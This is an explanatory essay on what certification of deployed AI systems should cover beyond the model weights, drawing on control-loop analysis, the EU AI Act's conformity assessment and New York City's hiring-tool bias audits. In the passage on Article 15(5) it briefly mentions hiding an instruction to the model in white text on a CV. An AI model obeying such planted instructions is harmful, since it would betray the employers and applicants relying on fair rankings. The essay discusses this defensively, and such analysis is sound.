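# What certification of a deployed AI system should cover beyond the model weights

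## What a certificate says and what a control loop contains

Certification of an AI system is a formal statement, by a body independent of both seller and buyer, that a named system meets a named standard. Buyers know the practice from electrical goods and security software, and some now ask for it when they buy AI. AI systems are awkward to certify. The core of the system is a file of weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. A certifier can copy that file and test it for weeks without it changing. But what the system does once deployed also depends on the software around the model, the people who use it, the companies that build, supply and run it, and what the market pays those companies for. How much of this a certificate should cover is an open question.

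The practice is also young. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the country's market for AI assurance, which means measuring and communicating whether a system deserves trust. According to the roadmap, technical standards for AI are still developing, so it is unclear what standards these systems, or the firms checking them, should meet. Its plans covered the training and quality of assurance providers but left certification of AI products out of scope. Most of the field's vocabulary therefore comes from older industries.

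### Evaluations, audits, certificates and assurance cases

An evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation operating it. This definition comes from *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside examination of the leading AI companies. Running a thousand refund requests through a model and counting the wrong approvals is an evaluation, even if nobody decided beforehand how many wrong approvals would be acceptable.

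ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary standard of two international standards bodies, defines an audit as a process of gathering information about an object and judging objectively how far it fulfils specified requirements. Someone has to write down those requirements before the audit starts. The object can be a product, service, process or management system, so a company that advertises an audit may have had only its procedures examined, not its product.

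Certification is the statement that can follow. ISO/IEC reserve the word for statements by third parties, meaning bodies that neither provide the object nor have a user's interest in it. A seller who vouches for its own product issues a declaration. Accreditation is a third party's statement that the certifier is competent and impartial. Buyers tend to miss the standard's caution that a statement of conformity gives no contractual or legal guarantee by itself.

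An assurance case is an argument that breaks a main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The main claim might be that "this agent will not pay out more than £2,000 a month in wrongful refunds", and the smaller claims might be that the model rejects forged receipts, the payment software caps every refund, and a clerk looks at the large ones. Brundage and colleagues use the older name "safety case" for a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe. This structure lets a reader see which of the smaller claims rest on something untested. An auditor can check the case, and a certifier can base a certificate on it.

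Two components of a certificate determine what a reader may infer from it. The first is the scope statement, where the certifier names the object, version, site and use that it examined, and anything outside that scope is unexamined. *Scope of certification*, from the European Union Agency for Railways, reproduces a 2012 standard's definition for certified products, in which the scope identifies the product, process or service, the certification scheme, and the standards applied, with their publication dates. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors of AI companies also list what was excluded and why, including cases where the company refused access. In a separate draft standard on evaluating the security of IT products, ISO/IEC warn that an evaluation is meaningful only in the context of the properties and methods the evaluators used, and advise purchasers to check whether that context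 fits their own situation.

The other component is the validity condition, a fact that must stay true for the certificate's conclusion to hold. Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, applies such conditions strictly. *What happens when a certified product changes?*, from the CC Users Forum, gives the example of a product whose certificate no longer applies once it moves from version 1.0 to version 1.0.1. The more telling rule for AI is in Common Criteria (2004), which also counts the same basic version as a changed product if it moves to a new operational environment, such as a different hardware or software platform. Even if the maker has not altered any code, the product must go through a maintenance process before the old certificate can extend to it.

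Brundage and colleagues want certificates for AI to work in a similar way. Each would specify the conditions it rests on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and the route by which the system reaches users, and a material change in any of them would trigger a downgrade or a review. They admit that nobody has agreed how large a change must be to count as material. Speed is another difficulty, because a company can change an AI system's instructions in an afternoon. The UK government cites a survey in which certification under Common Criteria took six months to a year on average.

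### One turn of a refund agent's loop

An imaginary online shop puts an AI agent in charge of refunds. An agent is a model that can take actions through software as well as produce text. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken and attaches a photograph. The message goes to the scaffold, the software that gives the model instructions, tools and memory and handles its output. The scaffold combines the message with the shop's refund policy and the order record. The model responds with a line of text, which the scaffold treats as a command to the payment tool. The tool checks that the £40 refund is below its limit and sends the money.

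The customer leaves a five-star rating and mentions on a forum which wording worked. Other customers copy it. At the end of the month, the shop's manager sees that ratings and refund costs have both risen, and rewrites the agent's instructions to require a second photograph. The system then responds differently to the next person with a broken lamp, although its weights haven't changed. This is a control loop, in which the system acts, the action has effects, and information about those effects changes what the system does next.

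The weights are the first of five parts. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. They proposed these definitions because laws and standards are vague about the distinction. In their survey, they found 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term and 43 of a model, and many blurred the two. The distinction can determine who is held responsible for harm. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court did not fault the underlying model, because it found that components outside the model had elicited the output.

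The control loop also contains the scaffold and the tools: the written policy, the order database, the memory of earlier conversations, and the payment tool with its limit. The shop can change most of these without asking whoever trained the model.

Users are the third part. They include the customers who share phrasings that have worked and the clerk who confirms large refunds. After a few hundred correct refunds, the clerk may stop reading them closely.

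The fourth part is organisations. The developer trains the model or builds the system. The deployer, here the shop, uses it in its business. Suppliers provide the cloud servers and the payment service, and one of them may replace a component overnight. The certifier also belongs on this list. If it tests only for forged receipts, the developer has a reason to prioritise them over other kinds of fraud.

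Market incentives are the fifth part, and the hardest to find because no file contains them. Suppose the shop pays the developer a fee for every request the agent closes without human help. The developer earns more from a lenient agent, because approving a doubtful claim closes it, while a refused customer comes back to argue. Over a year of small product decisions, the developer may well build a lenient agent without anyone intending to.

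Each route through these parts is a control path, such as the one from ratings to the manager, then to the written instructions, and then to the agent. One can estimate how many of these paths a certificate covers, though the estimate depends on how one weighs them.

Safety engineers can draw such paths using System Theoretic Process Analysis, which grew out of Nancy Leveson's work on accidents in complex systems. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts the technique to AI. The analyst draws a control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, with the controllers that have the most authority at the top. A controller, which may be a program, a person or an organisation, sends control actions to a controlled process and receives feedback from it. In the shop, the manager controls the agent through written instructions and gets feedback from a screen of monthly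 figures. The agent controls payments through a tool.

Every controller in the diagram also has a process model, its internal picture of the thing it controls. Rismani and colleagues tell analysts to look for missing feedback and inaccurate process models, because either can lead to harm even when every component works as designed. If the manager's screen shows ratings and total cost but no count of fraudulent claims, the manager will unknowingly adjust the agent in the wrong direction. Testing the weights or the payment tool would not reveal the problem. On this view, safety is a property of the whole arrangement. Rismani and colleagues tried the method on three cases: a warning system for sepsis in premature infants, an insulin dosing algorithm and text-to-image generators. The cases are good evidence that analysts can draw these diagrams for AI, but three cases can't show how many accidents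 the diagrams would prevent.

### The same part in two settings

Suppose the shop wants refunds to equal 8 per cent of sales. Every week the scaffold adds last week's percentage to the agent's instructions, and the agent becomes stricter if it was above the target and more lenient if it was below. Call the gap between the actual percentage and the target the error, *e*, in percentage points.

Two numbers govern what happens. The first, *k*, is the agent's response: how many points of correction it makes for each point of error. A certifier can measure this in isolation, by giving the agent a fixed set of requests and watching how its approvals shift. The second, *b*, is the strength of the reaction around it: how far the shop's real refund figure moves for each point of correction, once customers have adjusted to the new treatment. Next week's error is this week's error minus the effect of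 the correction:

*e*(next week) = *e*(this week) − *b* × *k* × *e*(this week) = (1 − *bk*) × *e*(this week)

After *n* weeks, the initial error has been multiplied by (1 − *bk*)ⁿ. It shrinks toward zero only if 1 − *bk* lies between −1 and 1, so *bk* must lie between 0 and 2. The following examples keep the agent fixed at *k* = 0.8, start one point above target, and vary only the surroundings.

| Reaction of the surroundings | Factor (1 − *bk*) | Error in weeks 0 to 4, in percentage points |
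|---|---|---|
| *b* = 1 | 0.2 | 1, 0.2, 0.04, 0.008, 0.002 |
| *b* = 2 | −0.6 | 1, −0.6, 0.36, −0.22, 0.13 |
| *b* = 3 | −1.4 | 1, −1.4, 1.96, −2.74, 3.84 |
| *b* = −0.5 | 1.4 | 1, 1.4, 1.96, 2.74, 3.84 |

At *b* = 1 customers hardly react, and the error is almost gone within a month. At *b* = 3 they react strongly. They stop claiming when they hear that the agent has turned strict and claim much more when they hear that it has turned soft, so each correction overshoots by more than the last. The bottom row shows a shop where strictness backfires, because customers respond to a refusal by splitting one large claim into several small ones that pass. All four rows have the same agent with the same measured response, so a certificate based on *k* alone would be identical for all of them.

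Measuring *k* is still useful, because a certifier who knows that *k* is 0.8 can work out that the loop settles for any *b* between 0 and 2.5 and write that range into the certificate as a validity condition. Somebody then has to measure *b* in the shop. The developer can't avoid the problem by building an agent that responds less strongly. With *k* = 0.2, the loop would settle for any *b* between 0 and 10, but in the calm shop it would carry over 80 per cent of the error from each week to the next and take about ten weeks to remove nine tenths of it. If *b* is negative, the loop won't settle for any positive *k*.

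This example is an illustration and doesn't model a language model, whose response shifts with the wording of each request and so can't be captured by a single number. Real customers learn, so *b* would drift, and real effects arrive late. Refunds also couldn't keep swinging wider, because someone would switch the agent off long before then. The algebra is still a counterexample to the idea that examining one part can settle how a loop behaves, since the same part behaves differently in different loops. Only observation can show whether, and how often, real deployments come near such a boundary.

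### The abstraction error

Brundage and colleagues call the mistake of trusting *k* alone an abstraction error, which is a wrong conclusion that comes from treating a part, or a simplified version, as if it were enough to judge the whole. The finding about the part may be true, but the inference from it to the whole is mistaken. They describe four ways of making this error.

Portfolio blindness occurs when an AI company runs many variants of its models at once and an auditor sees only some of them, perhaps the most visible or best-behaved. The refund agent's developer, for example, might submit its standard product for certification while a large retailer uses a special version with fewer refusals. Configuration drift occurs when the model stays the same but someone changes the instructions, filters, tools or memory, so last month's result no longer describes the current system. Even a small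 change could do this, such as the shop raising the agent's payment limit from £50 to £500.

Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. A tool that updates customers' bank details and the refund agent may each work as designed, yet together they let a thief with a stolen password collect other people's refunds. In the last form, a company may protect its public service well but its stored weights badly, and anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the public safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two leading AI companies have already had research-related intellectual property stolen.

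The mistake can also make a system look worse than it is. As they point out, strong controls elsewhere in a system may keep the risk low even when the model has worrying tendencies on its own. A hard limit of £50 in the payment tool caps the loss on any single refund, however badly the model judges the claim. A certifier who looked only at the weights might fail a system that is fit for its purpose.

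From this they conclude that the company as a whole is the most important unit for an auditor to examine, and they propose graded levels of assurance for such audits. Their argument against judging by components is convincing, but their case for the company is weaker, because a unit larger than a component can still be too small. Their proposal covers developers and leaves aside firms that only deploy what others built, such as the shop. They do say that checks on particular deployments should supplement it. In the refund example, much of the assurance would have to come from those checks, since *b* depends on the shop's customers and even a long audit of the developer could fail to measure it.

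## How the EU AI Act draws the boundary of a certified system

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, makes the scope of an examination a legal question. Companies that sell AI for sensitive purposes in the EU will have to show before the sale that the product meets the Act's requirements, so they must first decide what the product includes. The Act's boundary covers more than the weights but less than the control loop, and it depends heavily on what the seller writes in its own documents.

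### General-purpose models, AI systems and intended purpose

The Act regulates models and systems separately. A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can perform many tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. Providers of these models have had duties since August 2025. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists these as keeping technical documentation, adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds duties for the most capable models, including testing and incident reporting. These duties don't include a conformity assessment, the Act's term for demonstrating that a product meets its requirements. Only high-risk AI systems go through one.

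Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The Act also defines a general-purpose AI model, but not an AI model in general. This gap matters when a company needs to know whether a change altered the model or only the system. Sun and colleagues traced most definitions in laws and standards back to OECD documents, whose later versions made the ambiguity worse. Under Sun and colleagues' own definitions, fine-tuning (further training on new data) changes the model because it alters the trained parameters, while a new prompt or output filter changes only the system.

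Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name, so it roughly matches the developer in the refund example. A system is normally high-risk if its intended purpose appears in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas and includes recruitment at point 4(a). A separate high-risk category, under Annex I, covers AI in products that already need third-party safety assessment, such as certain medical devices. Two products with identical weights can therefore face very different rules if one company advertises a document summariser and the other a tool for ranking job applicants.

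Under the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that its provider presents as broadly applicable counts as high-risk unless all the provider's materials consistently exclude high-risk uses, so adding a disclaimer isn't enough. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption against widely marketed general-purpose systems and thinks it may set a high bar. Article 6(3) exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks. The Commission's example is converting the file formats of job applications. Adding a human reviewer doesn't change a system's classification, so a tool that scores or ranks applicants stays high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final choice.

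Customers can also become providers without selling anything. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a firm that creates an agent to sift CVs takes on the provider's duties, even if it did none of the original development. Cases where the firm makes no such decision are harder. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, an issue paper for the think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) describes human resources staff who use a general assistant to summarise CVs and sometimes to compare candidates. It is unclear whether this makes their employer a provider. He also considers an agent that drifts into high-risk work during a broader task. Article 25(1)(c), the rule for changes of purpose, is hard to apply to such an agent because nobody chose the new purpose.

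### Self-assessment and notified bodies

A CV-screening system can reach the EU market without any third party having examined it. Article 43(2) assigns it to internal control, the procedure in Annex VI, along with every other use in Annex III except biometrics. The provider carries out three checks:

1. It verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, which covers how the company designs, tests and maintains its AI.
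2. It examines the technical documentation to see whether the system meets the requirements for high-risk AI, which include risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy.
3. It verifies that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation.

The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary this is a declaration and not a certification. An employer who sees the CE mark on a CV screener may easily assume otherwise. (New York City, by contrast, requires an independent audit of some hiring tools.)

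For biometric systems in Annex III, such as remote face recognition, Article 43(1) lets the provider assess its own system (internal control) only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications that the Commission can adopt in their place. Harmonised standards are European technical standards written to match the law. Otherwise, the provider must go to a notified body, an assessment organisation designated by a national authority. AI in products covered by Annex I follows the existing procedure for that product, which then includes the AI requirements. If a medical device already needs assessment by a notified body, a notified body will also assess its AI.

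*Annex VII Conformity based on an assessment of the quality management system*, reproduced by Springlex, sets out the notified-body procedure. The provider applies to one body and declares that it has not applied to another. The body assesses the quality management system, then examines the technical documentation, with access to the training, validation and test data where it needs them. If the body is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run its own. It can get access to the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after all other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient. A notified body could therefore complete the Act's third-party procedure without examining the weights. This order makes sense for a boundary drawn around the system, since tests through the interface exercise the scaffold as well as the model.

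If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate that identifies the system, gives the conclusions of the assessment and states any conditions for validity. Article 44 limits certificates for Annex III systems to four years. The provider must also tell the body about any planned change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose, and the body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Under internal control, the provider makes that decision itself.

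### The five parts of a CV-screening loop

Schnurr uses the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs against a fixed competency profile. Suppose the vendor built the system on another company's language model. The table sorts the five parts of the loop by the article of the Act that applies to them. Most parts appear in more than one column because the Act often regulates both a part's design before sale and its use afterwards.

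| Part of the loop | Examined in the conformity assessment | Covered by a duty outside it | Covered by neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Data quality (Art. 10), accuracy and robustness (Art. 15) | Model supplier's documentation for firms that build on the model (Art. 53(1)(b)) | |
| Scaffold and tools | Technical documentation (Art. 11), event logs (Art. 12) | Component suppliers' help to the vendor, by written agreement (Art. 25(4)) | |
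| Users | Instructions (Art. 13), features for human oversight (Art. 14) | Competent people assigned to oversee the system (Art. 26(2)) | Applicants who learn what ranks well |
| Organisations | Vendor's quality management (Art. 17) | Retailer's monitoring (Art. 26(5)), vendor's monitoring after sale (Art. 72) | Retailer's hiring targets |
| Market incentives | | | Vendor's fees and sales targets |

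The weights and scaffold fall mainly under the assessment. The vendor is responsible for the weights even though it did not train them, because the accuracy requirement applies to the finished ranker, not to the language model alone. The model supplier's documentation helps the vendor meet that requirement but can't replace the vendor's own tests.

Duties concerning users and organisations mostly fall outside the assessment, though it partly covers human oversight. Article 14 requires the vendor to design the system so that a recruiter can understand its limits, stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, and override it. The assessment covers that design. The retailer must then find people with the competence, training and authority to oversee the system, but nobody checks before the first use that it has done so. A well-designed override button passes even if the recruiter gets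 no time to read the CVs. The assessment also covers the vendor's plan for monitoring the system after sale, because the plan is part of the technical documentation, but it can't cover the results, which don't exist yet.

Public employers must also assess such a system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it (Article 27). The same duty applies to some private firms, such as those providing public services, but not to an ordinary retailer.

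Article 15(4) covers feedback loops only in systems that continue to learn after sale. If the ranker learns from the retailer's hiring decisions, which its own rankings have influenced, the vendor must eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs come back as biased inputs. But a feedback loop can also form through people while the weights stay fixed. Recruiters may get used to the kind of candidate the tool prefers and rewrite the competency profile to match. Article 15(4) doesn't apply to this loop because the system itself hasn't learned anything.

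The Act also treats applicants' behavior unevenly. Article 15(5) requires protection against inputs designed to make a model err, which covers attacks such as hiding an instruction to the model in white text on a CV. Copying phrases that friends say rank well is not an attack, but if enough applicants do it, the rankings lose their value. The vendor may notice this through its monitoring under Article 72, but no article specifically requires anyone to measure how applicants adapt.

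No article of the Act specifically addresses market incentives. Annex IV, which lists what the technical documentation must contain, has no entry for how the vendor earns its money. If the retailer pays the vendor for each vacancy filled, the vendor gains from shortlists that managers accept quickly, and those may be full of people who resemble last year's hires. Bias tests could detect this pattern. A careful vendor could also include the fee in its risk management under Article 9, though the Act does not tell it to consider fees.

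### Which changes reopen the assessment

Under Article 3(23), a substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies its intended purpose. The law treats the changed system as new, and Article 43(4) requires a new assessment. Whoever makes the change becomes the provider, so a retailer that rebuilds the vendor's tool takes on the vendor's obligations. The new assessment may take less work than the first. Schnurr points to the 2022 Blue Guide, the Commission's general handbook on product rules, under which providers do not have to repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect.

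The exception for foreseen changes gives providers much more room to change a system than the version rule in Common Criteria does. A provider can specify in its first assessment that it will move to newer model versions, within stated limits on accuracy, and then do so without a new assessment. Schnurr notes that providers therefore have a strategic choice in how broadly they define that first assessment.

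There is still little official guidance on this test. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 deal only with classification, and when it published them, the Commission was still preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which governs responsibilities between firms. The answers below for the CV screener rest on the text of the Act and Schnurr's analysis, and a court could decide otherwise.

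If the vendor swaps the underlying language model and the rankings become noticeably more or less accurate, the system must be assessed again unless the vendor planned for the change. This applies even if average accuracy improves, because the new model may do worse for some groups of applicants. Article 43(4) has a related exception for systems that keep learning after sale, whose changes don't require a new assessment if the provider determined them in advance and documented them.

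Adding software that analyses video interviews probably means the system must be assessed again, unless the original assessment covered video. The software brings in a new kind of data, which creates new ways of treating applicants unfairly. Schnurr considers a retailer that adds video analysis and also starts scoring its own staff for promotion, and concludes that this is probably a substantial modification. It is less certain that adding video analysis alone would be one, but he lists external tools among the changes that can alter a system's risk profile.

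Whether a new prompt counts as a substantial modification depends on what the prompt does. Rewording the summary that recruiters see should change little. An instruction to prefer candidates with unbroken employment could lower the ranking of parents returning to work, and if nobody had assessed that effect, it would be hard to argue that compliance was unaffected. Schnurr's list includes revised prompts that unlock new capabilities. His closest example to a prompt change is a retailer that changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own settings screen. This may change the risk even though the code and training data stay the same, and he leaves open whether the modification is substantial. The vendor could reasonably argue that it had foreseen any setting it offered.

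Suppose recruiters who once read every CV come to rely on the ranker and interview its top five without looking further. This does not reopen the assessment, because Article 3(23) requires a change to the AI system, and the system has not changed. It could still affect applicants more than a new model version would, since nobody now catches the ranker's mistakes. The remaining protections are the retailer's duty to provide competent oversight and both firms' duties to monitor. Schnurr lists changes to human oversight arrangements among those that may matter. A formal decision to abolish the second reviewer might therefore count as a modification, even though the same outcome reached by habit would not.

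A vendor might also make ten adjustments in a year, none of them substantial, that together produce a very different product. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office, the Commission's unit for implementing the Act, consider a periodic check on whether a series of updates has together crossed the threshold, though the benefit would have to be weighed against the extra work for companies. The check seems worth having for a system under internal control, because otherwise the vendor is the first to judge whether each change is substantial.

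### The case for a narrow boundary

One can reasonably argue that even this boundary is too wide, and that formal assessment should stay as close to the model as possible. An assessor can identify a model exactly by computing a digital fingerprint of its weights file, and a buyer can confirm that its copy matches. No such fingerprint exists for a workplace. A narrow assessment can also serve many deployments, so companies that build on the same model don't each have to pay for the same tests.

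It would also be unfair to hold model suppliers responsible for what strangers do with their systems. Schnurr observes that a company with many customers over the internet may find it difficult or impossible to monitor every use of its system. He also warns that reading "substantial modification" broadly would discourage firms from improving their products. CERRE's series had support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would gain from a lenient reading, though Schnurr is equally open about the gaps that such a reading leaves. The appliedAI Institute, which trains companies in complying with the Act, adds that a company that draws the system boundary too broadly applies high-risk requirements to components that don't need them.

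Exact identification establishes which model file one has, but not what the model will do in a particular loop. An examination can be reused for properties that stay the same wherever the model is used. For example, a single examination of whether the weights have absorbed personal data could serve every customer. But a finding that the ranker treats applicants fairly under one retailer's competency profile cannot be assumed to hold under another's.

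Some problems do require examining the model itself. Sun and colleagues describe how Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train its model, then allowed the service back after OpenAI added disclosures. The disclosures changed the service, but the data may have remained embedded in the model. In another of their cases, Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition, used the narrow boundary as a defence, arguing that its algorithm was a neutral component separate from its database of faces. The company continued to operate in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, although Sun and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to privacy law.

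The main objection to the narrow view is that some duties end up belonging to no firm. Schnurr illustrates this with an imaginary hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors, each assessed separately. The first estimates a patient's risk before surgery. Its score influences the anaesthesia system and sets the alarm threshold of a third system, which monitors patients on the ward for deterioration and informs decisions about beds and discharge. The first vendor releases a planned update that makes its scores more accurate for elderly patients. Judged alone, the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the alarm system now receives scores from a range its vendor never validated, so it may start to miss deteriorating patients even though nobody has changed it.

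In this example, every vendor could have met its own obligations. Schnurr finds nothing in the Act that directly requires a firm that modifies a system to notify the original provider. Under Article 25(2), the original provider must cooperate with a firm that turns its system into a high-risk one, unless the provider clearly specified that the system was not to be changed in this way. Article 25(4), which covers component suppliers, has no such exception, so it is unclear whether a supplier that forbids high-risk use must still help its customer.

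The European Commission's draft closes part of the gap. When several AI systems are part of a more complex one and their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, the draft classifies the combination as a single system. This stops a vendor from splitting a CV ranker into modules that look harmless. The draft helps less with deciding who must assess the combination. The appliedAI Institute describes a hiring platform with a CV filter from one vendor, video analysis from another, a dashboard from a third and a note-writing assistant built by the employer. It advises documenting where the boundaries lie and allocating the duties by contract. This is sensible, but the parties can allocate only the risks they have noticed.

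The point about strangers' conduct is a good reason to limit a provider's liability, but a weaker one for leaving that conduct out of the assessment altogether. The vendor of the alarm system can't control the hospital's other suppliers, but it can state the range of scores for which its product works, and the hospital can check whether the scores stay within that range.

### Current dates and the readiness of notified bodies

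None of the high-risk requirements applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the date for Annex III systems such as CV screeners from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products under Annex I, the date is now 2 August 2028. According to Legal 500, these dates are fixed and will not move again just because standards are late. Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, with separate rules for systems meant for public authorities. A vendor that starts selling a CV screener to private employers in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design may never have to assess it.

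According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the harmonised standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest. Because that standard does not cover the requirements for accuracy or data, providers of biometric systems can't yet use the standards route to internal control. They will need notified bodies unless more standards or common specifications arrive in time.

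It is not clear that enough notified bodies will be ready. On 14 October 2026, the British Standards Institution (BSI), a standards body and large certification company, announced a pilot assessment for high-risk biometric AI. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* reports that the pilot follows Annex VII and reviews the technical documentation, the quality management system and, where applicable, the model's capabilities and datasets. BSI is not yet a designated notified body, so for now the service can only help providers prepare. The testing company DEKRA has accreditation from the Dutch Accreditation Council to assess the same kinds of system but has not announced a designation.

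## New York City's hiring audits, where the employer decides what is in scope

New York City requires an independent audit of some hiring software, which the EU doesn't require for most such software. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) forbids employers and employment agencies to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) set 5 July 2023 as the start of enforcement, according to its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The audit's calculations are mostly simple division. Whether an employer needs an audit depends on how it uses the tool, and the employer is the first, and often the only, party to judge that.

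### Which tools the law covers

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a simplified output, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation. The software is in scope only if the employer uses that output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under the rule DCWP adopted in 2023, this means relying on the output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people. The law firm Proskauer calls this definition narrow.

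Suppose a firm decides whom to interview by giving 40 per cent of the marks to the software's score, 30 to a written test and 30 to a recruiter's reading of the CV. The software outweighs everything else, so the firm needs an audit. If the firm raises the test to 40 per cent and cuts the recruiter's reading to 20, the software no longer outweighs every other criterion. The firm now needs no audit, provided it doesn't let the score overrule the rest, although the software and its scores are the same and the recruiter counts for less than before. Many firms have no fixed weights, and then the answer depends on what goes on in recruiters' heads. (Under the EU's draft guidelines, by contrast, the recruiter's role makes no difference to the classification.)

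Neither the law nor the 2023 rule requires employers to tell the city that they use such a tool, or to record why they consider it exempt. DCWP can disagree with an employer's judgement, but it first has to find out that the employer uses the tool.

An employer that accepts that the rule covers it must publish on its website the date of the audit, the source of the data, the date it began using the tool, and the number of applicants, selection rate and impact ratio for each group. It must also tell candidates who live in the city, ten business days in advance, that a tool will assess them and which qualifications the tool will consider. Candidates can ask for another selection process, but the rule doesn't require the employer to offer one. An employer that considers itself exempt publishes nothing, so outsiders can't distinguish it from an employer that has no such software.

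### The impact ratio

For a tool that selects people, the auditor computes each group's selection rate, which is the number selected divided by the number who applied. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If the tool selects 40 of 100 applicants in one group and 24 of 80 in another, the rates are 40 per cent and 30 per cent, and the second group's impact ratio is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. The auditor calculates these ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

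A ratio of 0.75 falls below the four-fifths rule, the usual threshold of 0.8 for spotting possible discrimination in US employment law. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes 0.75 has complied with it and can keep using the tool, although other discrimination law still applies. The city's rule includes an example audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which Asian women have a ratio of 0.33, and the rule attaches no consequence to that figure. The ratio is also unstable when samples are small. In the invented example, selecting two more people from the second group would raise it from 0.75 to 0.81.

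The rule lets auditors pool data from several employers, and pooling can hide a bias completely:

| Job | Group A selected | Group B selected | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 (group A) |
| Finance | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 (group B) |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

*Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) describes a Stanford University study of 4 million applications to 1,700 positions, all screened by one vendor's system. The overall figures didn't show the problem, but when the researchers examined each position separately, they found that 26 per cent of Black applicants and 15 per cent of Asian applicants had applied for positions where their group fell below the four-fifths threshold. A low ratio for one job isn't proof of discrimination, since the applicants may have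 differed in their qualifications. But US employment law judges such effects one position at a time, so an employer with a clean pooled audit may still be exposed to discrimination claims.

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Recruiters rarely interview everyone above the median. If two groups of 100 applicants each have 50 people above it, the impact ratio is 1.00, which means the groups' rates are equal. But if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, and nine of them belong to the first group, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.11. An auditor who has only the scores can't see this disparity, because the cut-off is part of the employer's procedure.

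The audit also counts only people who applied. If 30 qualified members of the second group had given up after reading that software would screen them, the audit would still record 24 selected out of 80. Under the 2023 rule, an audit expires after a year, but the rule doesn't specify any change to the tool or its settings that would end it sooner. An employer could therefore raise its cut-off the day after the audit and keep the published figures.

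The required categories don't include age or disability, though both feature in *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in which a rejected applicant accuses the software company Workday of discrimination. The calculation also doesn't measure whether the tool picks good workers, so choosing applicants at random would produce a ratio close to 1 with enough applicants.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit can leave out some historical data, such as data from particular periods, if the published summary discloses the choice. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) name data requirements, demographic coverage and the impact ratio itself among the areas that need attention.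 Their company sells audit software for this law, so they have an interest in a more demanding law, but they have also read many of the audits.

### How many employers posted an audit

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators check 391 employers as a job seeker would. They found audit reports for 18 employers (under 5 per cent) and notices telling candidates about a tool for 13 (just over 3 per cent).

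The study can't establish that the other 95 per cent were breaking the law. An employer without a posted audit may be in breach, but it may also use no such software, or use software that ranks applicants but give the ranking no more weight than an interview. It may also have posted the audit somewhere the student didn't look. Wright and colleagues call this condition "null compliance", because employers have so much discretion over whether they are covered that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether they comply.

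Nearly all of the audits they did find reported impact ratios above 0.8. Most hiring tools may have ratios that high, or employers with worse figures may have decided that the law didn't apply to them, since a published ratio of 0.6 would help a rejected applicant sue. The published audits don't show which explanation is right, so they are a poor sample for judging hiring software in general.

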